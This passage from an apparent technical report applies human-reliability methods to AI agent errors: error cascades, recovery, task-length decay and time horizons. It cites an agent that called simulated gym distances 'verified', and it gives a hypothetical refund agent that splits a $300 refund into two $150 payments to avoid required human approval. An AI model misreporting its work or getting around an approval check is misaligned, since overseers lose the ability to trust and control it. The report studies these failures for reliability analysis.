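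AI models are poor at finding the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software, picking the right step in 26.8 percent of the faulty runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on computer use, with 32.3 percent. Models often came close, and counting any answer within three steps as correct raised GPT-5.5's software score from 21.9 to 48.7 percent. The models also struggled to detect whether a software run contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82 percent of the faulty runs, but 39 percent of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the faulty runs.

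### After a correct step and after a wrong one

The table compares the measured error rates with the rates that THERP's middle levels of dependence would predict. It uses the error rate after a correct step as N, the basic error probability.

| Domain | After a correct step | After a wrong step | THERP, moderate | THERP, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0% | 40.4% | 17% | 52% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 19% | 53% |

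On the scale that Yang and Park use, the software rate lies 39 percent of the way from N to 1, between moderate and high dependence. The computer-use rate lies 56 percent of the way, slightly above high. Swain and Guttmann chose their levels because the results looked believable, so it is striking that the measured rates fall in the same range. But THERP assigns a level to a particular pair of actions, while these figures are averages over every pair of neighbouring steps, some of which may be nearly independent and others completely dependent.

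A team that used an unreliable AI model to label errors in its logs could easily underestimate how much one error raises the chance of the next. Suppose the model catches every real error in the software runs but also flags 5 percent of the correct steps at random. The measured error rate after a wrong step would fall from 40 to 26 percent, and the rate after a correct step would rise from 3 to 8 percent. An error would then appear about three times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, instead of 13 times.

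### A two-state chain

The two software rates are enough to build a simple model, in which each step is either correct or wrong and its error probability depends only on the step before. A correct step leads to a wrong one with probability 0.030. A wrong step leads to another wrong one with probability 0.404, and therefore to a correct one with probability 0.596. In the long run, agents must switch from correct to wrong as often as they switch back. If w is the share of wrong steps, then 0.030 × (1 − w) = 0.596 × w, which gives

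w = 0.030 ÷ (0.030 + 0.596) = 0.048

So about 4.8 percent of steps are wrong in the long run, close to the 4.3 percent in the labelled software runs (737 of 17,117 steps).

To complete a 28-step run without an error, the agent has to get every step right. If the first step also has a 3 percent error probability, the chance of this is 0.97^28, or about 43 percent. If errors were independent and every step had the average error rate of 4.8 percent, the chance would be 0.952^28, or about 25 percent.

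In both calculations, the average run has about 1.3 wrong steps. With independent errors, 75 percent of runs contain a mistake, and those runs average 1.8 wrong steps each. Errors cluster in the chain, so only 57 percent of runs contain a mistake, but those runs average 2.3 wrong steps. Once an agent in the chain has taken a wrong step, the chance that its next two steps are also wrong is 0.404², or 16 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if errors were independent.

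### More clean runs than the chain predicts

We can also check the chain's predictions against the labelled runs. Annotators marked no mistake in 54 percent of the software runs (306 of 565), somewhat more than the predicted 43 percent. The prediction for computer use is far too low: 17 percent of 33-step runs without a marked mistake, compared with an actual 55 percent (1,022 of 1,851).

Differences in run length explain some of this, because short runs are more often clean. The labels also matter, because annotators found no single decisive mistake in 588 of the failed runs, so a run can count as clean here and still fail.

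The larger problem is that the chain uses only the last step to predict the next. The 6,257 wrong steps in computer use form roughly 2,600 separate streaks, since each wrong step has a 41.9 percent chance of ending its streak. The chain predicts that about 83 percent of runs would contain a streak, but only 45 percent do, with an average of about three streaks each. An agent that has made a mistake and returned to correct steps is therefore more likely to make another than an agent that has made none. Either the old mistake is still causing trouble, or the task was harder from the start.

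### Hard tasks, weaker models and linked labels

Differences between runs can produce this pattern even if no error ever causes another. Suppose 92 percent of runs have a 1 percent chance of error at each step, the other 8 percent have a 50 percent chance, and errors within a run are independent. Across all runs, the error rate is then 41 percent after a wrong step and 3.1 percent after a correct one, almost exactly the software figures. The rate is higher after a wrong step because that step probably came from one of the error-prone runs. Under this mixture, 69 percent of 28-step runs would be clean. The observed 54 percent lies between that and the chain's 43 percent, so both explanations may be partly right.

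The tasks differed in difficulty. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the two datasets behind the software and computer-use labels, and sorts its tasks into 340 categories. All five models in the study could solve 66 of them, and no model could solve another 65. The models also differed in how often they succeeded. With a generous limit on steps, GPT-5 solved 47 percent of its tasks and Qwen3-Coder solved 32 percent.

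Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such differences can be in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They studied programs that predict whether a run will fail. These predictors are usually scored by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. In one example, an agent solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that rates every run by its task's failure rate scores 0.90 over the 20 runs without examining any individual run, but only 0.5 when comparing runs of the same task.

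On full benchmarks, a predictor of this kind scored up to 0.945, but more than 99.93 percent of the comparisons behind such scores were between different tasks or different models. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, predictors that read the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The predictors did better later in the run and with weaker agents. Pooling tasks and models can therefore make a run look as if it is going wrong when its task is merely hard. These scores concern the failure of whole runs, so they don't show how much of TRAVERSE's step-to-step effect is due to difficulty.

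The labelling rule is a third possible source of correlation. For failed runs, Li and colleagues started from the failing test and traced the problem back through the preceding steps to the earliest bad decision. If an agent edits the wrong file and then builds on that edit, this method tends to link the steps and mark them together. Under their own rule, Rahman and colleagues judge whether each step was wrong on the evidence available at the time, which should exclude some steps that merely followed from an earlier mistake.

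Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges separate new mistakes from those caused by earlier ones. New mistakes fell from 58 percent of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last third. This is consistent with earlier mistakes causing later ones, but two judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new (a score of 0.64).

### Planting mistakes in the history

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues avoids most of these problems because the researchers decided which mistakes the model would see. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the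 right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the history contained no mistakes, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so context length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but planted mistakes made them worse too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

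Earlier errors did not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because they worked out each turn afresh. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

Dropping old turns from the context helped the affected models, and was safe because the task needed only the latest total. Asking models to recheck their work worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly gained and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

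The experiment shows that seeing mistakes can cause more mistakes, at least in some models. Kimi K2 also produced some of TRAVERSE's runs, so this effect may explain part of those results. An agent's mistakes can also cause later errors by leaving its environment in the wrong state. If a refund agent opens the wrong order, it may then calculate correctly from the wrong price. Reasoning afresh at each step won't prevent this unless the agent also checks the order again.

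Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic work by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (a simulated household). They were looking for agents that repeated their mistakes. A hard task could also cause that repetition, so these percentages are only weak evidence that earlier errors caused later ones.

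### Repeated runs of the same task

Another way to control for task difficulty is to compare runs of the same task by the same model. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) does this with Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, email and online shop software. In 515 of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs, the model both succeeded and failed at least once.

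For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Lee counted a call to any other tool as a departure from the usual route. After a departure, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be a departure too, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1 percent. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and adjusts for some runs containing more departures than others. The increase was slightly larger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7 points).

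This rules out the simplest version of the difficulty argument, because a difference between tasks can't explain a pattern within a single run. But a departure is only an unusual choice of tool, which may be sensible. The measure also counts repeated use of one tool as a series of departures. In one of Lee's examples, two runs made the same first five calls, then one finished successfully while the other switched to a tool for fetching web pages and made 32 more unusual calls. An agent that needs to read ten web pages would produce a similar streak without making any mistake.

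Lee argues that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure. Successful and failed runs used similar tools in the first half and differed clearly only near the end, so a single bad choice at the start is unlikely to explain most failures. But Lee acknowledges that something else within a run could cause both the drift and the failure. For example, an early misreading of the task could do this if it affected the agent's choice of tools only later.

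The shop could get a more reliable answer by combining the two approaches. In an invented example, testers take 400 refund requests and, in a random half, insert a wrong order into the run as if the agent had chosen it. The agent gets the next step wrong in 60 of those 200 runs (30 percent) and in 4 of the other 200 (2 percent). Hard requests are equally common in both halves, so the planted mistake must have caused the difference. If the error rate after a natural mistake of the same kind is 45 percent in ordinary logs, the extra 15 percentage points probably reflect harder requests, or natural mistakes that are harder to spot than planted ones.

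Testers could also plant a mistake that no later step uses, such as a wrong sum in a finished side calculation. If the agent still makes more errors afterwards, seeing the mistake in its context is probably the cause, and the shop could try removing old text. If only the wrong order leads to more errors, looking up the order again before the payment would be a better remedy.

### Clean, contaminated and failed

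The two-state chain can't describe recovery because it counts an agent as recovered after any correct step, even if the agent is still working on the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues use a model with three states instead. A clean run has no uncorrected error, a contaminated run has an error that the agent can still repair, and a failed run can't recover. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

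Wang and colleagues use illustrative values of 3 percent for q and 5 percent for b, then vary r. The first and last rows of the table use their values. The middle rows use recovery rates chosen to match TRAVERSE, in which agents still solved the task in 19 percent of faulty computer-use runs and 72 percent of faulty software runs.

| Recovery rate per step (r) | Contaminations that end in recovery | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
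|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 1.2% | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| 12.9% | 72% | 49% | 42% |
| 25% | 83% | 64% | 58% |

The second column is r ÷ (r + b), because a contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails. With r at 25 percent, only one contamination in six leads to failure, so the run's long-term risk of failure is about 3 percent divided by six, or 0.5 percent per step.

Without recovery, an agent would need an error rate of about 0.6 percent instead of 3 percent to reach the same 64 percent after 100 steps. Halving the error rate to 1.5 percent would get it only to 31 percent. For long jobs, helping the agent repair its mistakes may therefore be more useful than modestly improving the model. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated q, r and b for a real agent. The model also assumes that recovery is equally likely at every step, but some mistakes are obvious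 at once and others stay hidden until the end.

### Why software agents recover more often

Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between 72 and 19 percent to feedback. A failing test shows a software agent that something is wrong, and a passing test confirms the repair. Agents working in a terminal often get no such confirmation, so they may know they have a problem without finding a fix that works. The gap does not arise because software agents are better at noticing their mistakes. In 76 percent of the faulty software runs, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the error, while computer-use agents usually acknowledged theirs.

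In both software and computer-use work, agents were about as likely to solve the task whether or not they had noticed their mistake. Software agents solved it in 76 percent of cases either way. Computer-use agents solved it in 18 percent of cases when they had noticed and 16 percent when they had not. Pooling the two domains would make noticing look harmful, because computer-use agents notice their mistakes more often but recover from them less often.

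Nobody assigned the feedback at random, so other differences between the two kinds of task could explain part of the gap. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same software tasks with and without the tests. The shop could similarly have its payment tool return the customer's name and the product in half of its test runs, and only a confirmation number in the rest.

Feedback seems to help most when it is explicit. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers made tools return faulty results. Agents flagged 91 percent of the faults that came with an error message but only 59 percent of those that returned a plausible wrong value. In TRAVERSE, when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught a mistake in only about one run in seven. About 84 percent of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that annotators had labelled correct, so the last step usually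 gives a reviewer no hint of the problem.

### Evidence that agents didn't use

Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error in 68 of their 95 failed runs. In 41 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

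Like the early HuREX data, the study leaves out successes, so it includes no runs in which an agent read the evidence, fixed the mistake and succeeded. Its figures therefore don't show that agents ignore contrary evidence 88 percent of the time. The labels are also uncertain. The AI annotator placed the origin of the error within one step of the human label in 59 percent of the runs where the two could be compared.

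In 34 of the runs, agents responded when something flagged a problem, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the agent's next action but not the false belief behind the mistake. For example, if the refund agent wrongly believes that a parcel has come back, a rejected payment may lead it to try another payment method instead of checking the parcel.

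For the same reason, going back to an earlier point in the run often wouldn't have helped. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

### Starting again

Abandoning a contaminated run is sometimes easier than repairing it. Lee estimates that restarting runs three quarters of the way through, if they are among the third that have strayed furthest from the usual tools, would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 percent. Lee calculated this from past runs and did not test it experimentally, and the estimate covers only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds.

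Stopping runs early needs a much better predictor than those now available. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed past runs with a fixed budget, early stopping helped only if the predictor scored about 0.84 to 0.93 on runs of the same task. The early predictors they tested scored barely above 0.5, and as a result many of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Choosing among finished runs is easier because the whole record is available. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in runs and used it to pick the most promising of about five attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. The chosen attempts succeeded 90.2 percent of the time, versus 81.8 percent for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

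The refund shop could use any of these methods until the agent pays the refund. After that, a restarted agent might have no record that the first run had already paid. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation repeated the original action in 53 percent of trials. The shop would therefore need the payment system to refuse a second refund on the same order.

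## Error rates by task type and task length

HEART assumes that each generic task type has one nominal error probability. An agent version would need error rates that hold across tasks of the same type and rise predictably as tasks get longer. Several 2026 studies measured agents' success by field and task length. They give little support for a single error rate per field, and their results differ on how success falls with length, partly because they measure length in different units.

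### Software, web research and documents

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, on 396 tasks. The tasks covered three fields and four lengths, with 33 tasks for each combination. Each model tried every task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs in total.

Each task had three to six weighted subtasks, so agents could earn partial credit. These are the average scores in the simpler harness, by how long the task would take a person:

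| Field | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The software score halved while the document score hardly moved. One likely reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many tool calls an agent needs. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same human length needs 15 to 25. If every call had a 3 percent chance of ruining the task, an agent would succeed 83 percent of the time with 6 calls and 54 percent with 20. The two fields could therefore have very different success curves even if the error rate per call were the same.

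HEART also assumes that a harder type of task is harder for everyone by about the same factor. The results for tasks over 30 minutes allow a rough test of this. To predict how often a model will fail at software, an engineer would multiply its failure rate at web research by the ratio of software failures to web failures in the other nine models.

| Model | Web failures | Ratio in other models | Predicted software failures | Actual software failures |
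|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 1.05 | 33% | 87.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 54.5% | 1.24 | 68% | 30.3% |

Both predictions are badly wrong, in opposite directions. Software was the hardest field for seven of the ten models, and web research was the hardest for the other three.

The second harness, which let agents keep notes, didn't improve any model's partial-credit score on tasks over 30 minutes, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's from 0.85 to 0.71.

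### Does success fall faster than the simple formula predicts?

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than the independent-steps formula predicts. They treat a 5–30 minute task as two short tasks in a row and a 30–120 minute task as four. If the steps were independent, a model that succeeds on a short task with probability p would succeed on a 30–120 minute task with probability p⁴.

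Average success was 76.3 percent on short tasks, 59.8 percent on medium ones, 50.5 percent on long ones and 52.1 percent on very long ones. The average fell more slowly than predicted, since 0.763⁴ is about 34 percent. This calculation exaggerates the gap because the ten models differ so much. Raising each model's short-task success rate to the fourth power and then averaging gives 46 percent.

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, actual |
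|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 46% | 50.5% |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. The other two, GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B, did worse. GLM-4.5 Air's shortfall is well within the margin of error. Qwen3 30B's shortfall is larger, but its success rate on short tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 84 percent, which would put its predicted success rate on long tasks between 20 and 51 percent.

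The claim fits the results better on medium tasks, where six of the ten models fell below the p² prediction. Mistral Nemo dropped from 53.5 to 12.1 percent, compared with a predicted 29 percent. But the ten models averaged only about 2 percentage points below the prediction.

The exponent of four is doubtful because no single exponent fits every field. It suits the software examples, where short tasks take 4 to 6 steps and long ones take 15 to 25. Document tasks grow much less, from 3 to 5 steps in a short example to 4 to 8 in a long one.

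Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decline to errors making other errors more likely. But if the average error rate per step stays the same, linked errors make flawless runs more common, as in THERP's formulas for necessary actions. For success to fall faster than the formula predicts, the steps in long tasks must be riskier than those in short ones. GLM-4.5 Air's results suggest that they sometimes are, because the share of its runs that ended before it finished the first subtask rose from 1 percent on short tasks to 25 percent on very long ones.

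Some failures may also come from the harness, which ended a run once the model had read 120,000 tokens. Long tasks are more likely to reach that limit.

### Counting required steps

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by building tasks with a known number of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models, from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, on four artificial tasks of this kind, in 10,664 runs of 2 to 32 steps. In three of the tasks, the model updated account balances, tracked a changing variable or made a series of edits to a short piece of text. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time.

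The independent-steps formula fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success typically stayed almost perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. Among the first three tasks, success fell fastest for text edits and slowest for tracking a variable, and this order was fairly consistent across models. These results are closer to what HEART needs than the results by field, although the tasks are much simpler than real work.

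In the hidden chain task, results from short chains can greatly overestimate success on longer ones. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87 percent of runs with 8 steps, so the formula predicts 76 percent at 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13 percent. GPT-4o-mini solved every 4-step chain but only 20 percent of the 8-step ones. Every published rate for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but these drops are too large to be chance.

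Mittal also reports that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and takes this to mean that the hazard rises during a run. The averages don't establish that, because they include steps taken after the first error, which don't count towards the hazard, and agents rarely recovered from errors.

Mittal's projections to other benchmarks have a related problem. The average reliability per step is 0.61, which implies a success rate of about 2 percent at 8 steps, but Mittal projects 42 percent. Mittal may have averaged separate projections for very different models and tasks. If so, the 42 percent describes that particular mix, and a team couldn't use it to predict how its own agent will perform.

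Mittal also tested the effect of the number of steps separately from that of the amount of text. Putting all the operations in one message had little effect on how fast success declined as steps were added. Shortening the history that models could see made success decline faster, and Mittal suggests this was because it removed earlier reasoning the models still needed. Sinha and colleagues had found that dropping old turns helped, but their task needed only the latest total.

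### Four ways to measure one refund

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) defines a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent that repeats its mistakes doesn't make the task longer. For example, finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200 has a length of eight actions.

The HORIZON benchmark makes tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. In more than 3,100 runs across four fields (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots), success typically held up or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a small extension for web and robot agents, and later for operating-system and database agents.

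However, Wang, Bai and colleagues plot success against the number of extensions, not the number of actions. One extension adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, but it adds another task to a web or robot job. Web agents may therefore seem to break down early partly because each extension gives them more to do.

The unit matters just as much for the refund agent. Suppose it completes 90 percent of refunds, and a typical refund would take a person six minutes. The error rate depends on what the shop counts (the figures are invented):

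| Unit of length | Units in one refund | Error rate per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of human work | 6 | 1.7% |
| Tool calls | 12 | 0.9% |
| Required actions | 5 | 2.1% |
| Whole subtasks | 1 | 10% |

Required actions are the most useful unit for predicting performance on an untested job. The shop can count them in advance, and the count doesn't depend on how fast a person works or how often the agent retries. They are harder to count when a job has several good solutions or when the agent has to discover what the job requires.

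Even an accurate error count from short tasks may miss kinds of errors that occur in long ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning and memory errors become dominant as tasks get longer. For example, an agent told at the start never to touch a payments database may follow that rule for ten steps but propose a change to the database much later, a risk that a five-step test would not measure.

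### METR's time horizons and the constant hazard

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes human professionals. It gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

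METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need less time.

A shop that needs 99 percent success has to extend the curve far from its midpoint. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), discusses a simple way to do this, which Ord had proposed earlier and now considers probably wrong. It assumes a constant hazard, so that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human work. This is the independent-steps formula with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

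P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

Like a radioactive atom with a half-life, an agent with a 27-hour horizon that has completed the first 27 hours' worth of a task would still have an even chance of completing the next 27. Solving for t gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p:

t = T × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For p = 0.99, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.0145. Multiplying it by 27 hours, or 1,620 minutes, gives about 23 minutes.

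### A hazard that falls with task length

Ord changed position after Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change:

P(success) = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. METR's usual logistic curve fitted about as well, and each curve was the better choice for seven of the 14 models.

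The table compares the three curves for a 27-hour horizon. The Weibull curve uses a k of 0.6, which Ord considers typical of agents, and the logistic curve is set to match it at 80 percent success.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes | 81 minutes |
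| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |

At a 99 percent success rate, the Weibull and logistic curves both give a horizon of only a few minutes. The two horizons differ by a factor of about two in this example, but Ord says the Weibull horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one in Hamilton's analysis. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible and calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

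Hamilton takes the falling hazard to mean that agents get better as a run goes on, perhaps by overcoming problems. But METR's data show only whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Differences between tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant within each task. Suppose agents have a 1 percent risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks and a 20 percent risk on the other half. They would then succeed on 51 percent of ten-hour tasks and 41 percent of twenty-hour tasks. About half of the runs would seem to fail in the first ten hours and less than a fifth of the rest in the next ten, because most runs on the risky tasks would already have failed.

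A falling hazard across tasks is therefore compatible with the evidence that errors within a run lead to more errors.

### Later fits

METR (2026) compared about a dozen curves in a March note. To test them, it left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, while the Weibull curve and several others did about as well as METR's standard curve.

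The note also shows how strongly a few failures on easy tasks affect these curves. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of a little over one hour. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon rose to over two. A constant hazard would put the 80 percent horizon at 3.9 hours for the original results and 2.9 hours for the changed ones. Much of the departure from a constant hazard therefore came from failures on these short, easy tasks.

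METR tried to allow for failures on trivial tasks by capping the success rate at 99.5 percent. It borrowed the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at such tasks 0.5 to 1 percent of the time. If an agent has such a cap, it cannot reach a 99.9 percent success rate on any task, however short.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the shape of the curve from the data. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. This flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard, under which a model with a 30-minute horizon would succeed on 95 percent of 2-minute tasks but only 50 percent of 30-minute tasks. Their curves also predicted unseen task families better than METR's shared-slope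 curve on all 12 of their measures, though some improvements were small.

Repeated runs also suggest differences between tasks. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83 percent of the time. If runs were independent and length alone determined the chance of success, this would have happened about 60 percent of the time. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information about a task type than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

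Errors in the human times also affect the fits. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be from 12 to 62 hours, and a 23-minute horizon could be from 10 to 54 minutes.

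### Why nobody can fit the 99 percent horizon yet

In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. This agrees with the 3 ÷ n rule, under which 300 successes with no failures put the failure rate below 1 percent. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks be broken or wrongly marked. If 2 percent were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98 percent, and its 99 percent horizon would be zero. The 23-minute figure and the shorter ones are therefore extrapolations.

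A time horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to other work. According to METR's January note, an earlier comparison found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may have changed. More recently, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. This is a commentator's rough comparison of estimated benchmark horizons with horizons on messier real tasks.

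### Task types worth testing

These results don't support a HEART-style table with one error rate for "software" and another for "web research". It would be more promising to classify each required action by what the agent has to do, such as finding a record, applying a rule, calculating an amount or carrying out a payment. The classification would also record whether the agent has to remember something from much earlier, and whether the environment would reveal a mistake. Mittal's results suggest that the kind of operation affects error rates, and the TRAVERSE runs suggest that feedback also affects them. Nobody has yet shown that actions classified this way have stable error rates in real work.

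Each task type should have a range of error rates, because tasks of the same type still differ. The shop should estimate these rates separately for each model and harness until it has evidence that the differences between task types carry over to other models and harnesses.

The shop can test the classification by predicting the results for a job it left out of the fit:

1. Two people classify the required actions in every job before seeing any results.
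2. The shop estimates error rates from all jobs except one, such as exchanges.
3. It predicts the success rate for exchanges from their required actions.
4. It runs the agent on exchanges, compares the result with the prediction, then repeats the process with each other job left out.

Leaving out random runs would be too easy a test, because the fit would already include other attempts at the same requests.

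The predictions also need simpler rivals. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80 percent of exchanges. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. In this invented example, the classification predicts exchanges best:

| Basis of prediction | Predicted success | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
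| Average of the other jobs | 92% | 0.1744 |
| Number of required actions | 88% | 0.1664 |
| Number and type of required actions | 81% | 0.1601 |

The scores look similar because even a perfect forecast of 80 percent would score 0.16. The shop should compare how far each score is above that minimum.

One good prediction for a left-out kind of job could be luck. METR had about 80 task families to leave out, but a shop may have only five kinds of job and would probably need to build more test jobs. It should also leave out a whole model and test whether the differences in error rates between task types in older models predict those in the new one. If task types don't predict error rates better than the number of actions alone, the shop can stop labelling jobs by type.

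## Cheating and rule-breaking

The error rates above mostly cover accidental errors. An agent can also break a rule because doing so improves its score or gets around an obstacle. Human reliability analysts have usually treated such acts separately or left them out.

### Errors and violations

In *Human Error* (1990), which is on the NRC's reading list for trainee analysts, the psychologist James Reason classifies unsafe acts by what the person intended. A slip is an error in carrying out a good plan. In a mistake, the person acts as intended, but the plan is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intent to harm, whereas sabotage is intended to do harm.

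Suppose the shop requires a person to approve any refund over $200, and a customer is owed $300. The agent makes a slip if it plans to ask for approval but leaves out the call. It makes a mistake if it misreads the limit as $400. It commits a violation if it reads the limit correctly, gets no reply from the approver and pays two refunds of $150 instead.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident showed why analysts needed the distinction. In the half hour before the explosions, the operators broke major operating rules, but all their actions served their goal of repeatedly testing an electrical device intended as a safety measure.

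Swain and Guttmann's handbook excludes sabotage but covers some deliberate acts. If an operator does something wrong believing it is correct, or better than the official method, THERP counts this as an intentional error. The handbook's tables give a probability of 0.5 for failing to use a checklist properly. But that number covers both people who forget the checklist and people who choose not to use it, and THERP has no factor for how much effort a shortcut would save.

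One of HEART's error-producing conditions is an incentive to use more dangerous procedures, but it can at most double the error probability. ATHEANA's unsafe actions include breaking a rule for what seems like a good reason. Sabotage remains the responsibility of plant security, partly because a saboteur can choose the moment when the safeguards are weakest.

### What an accidental error rate leaves out

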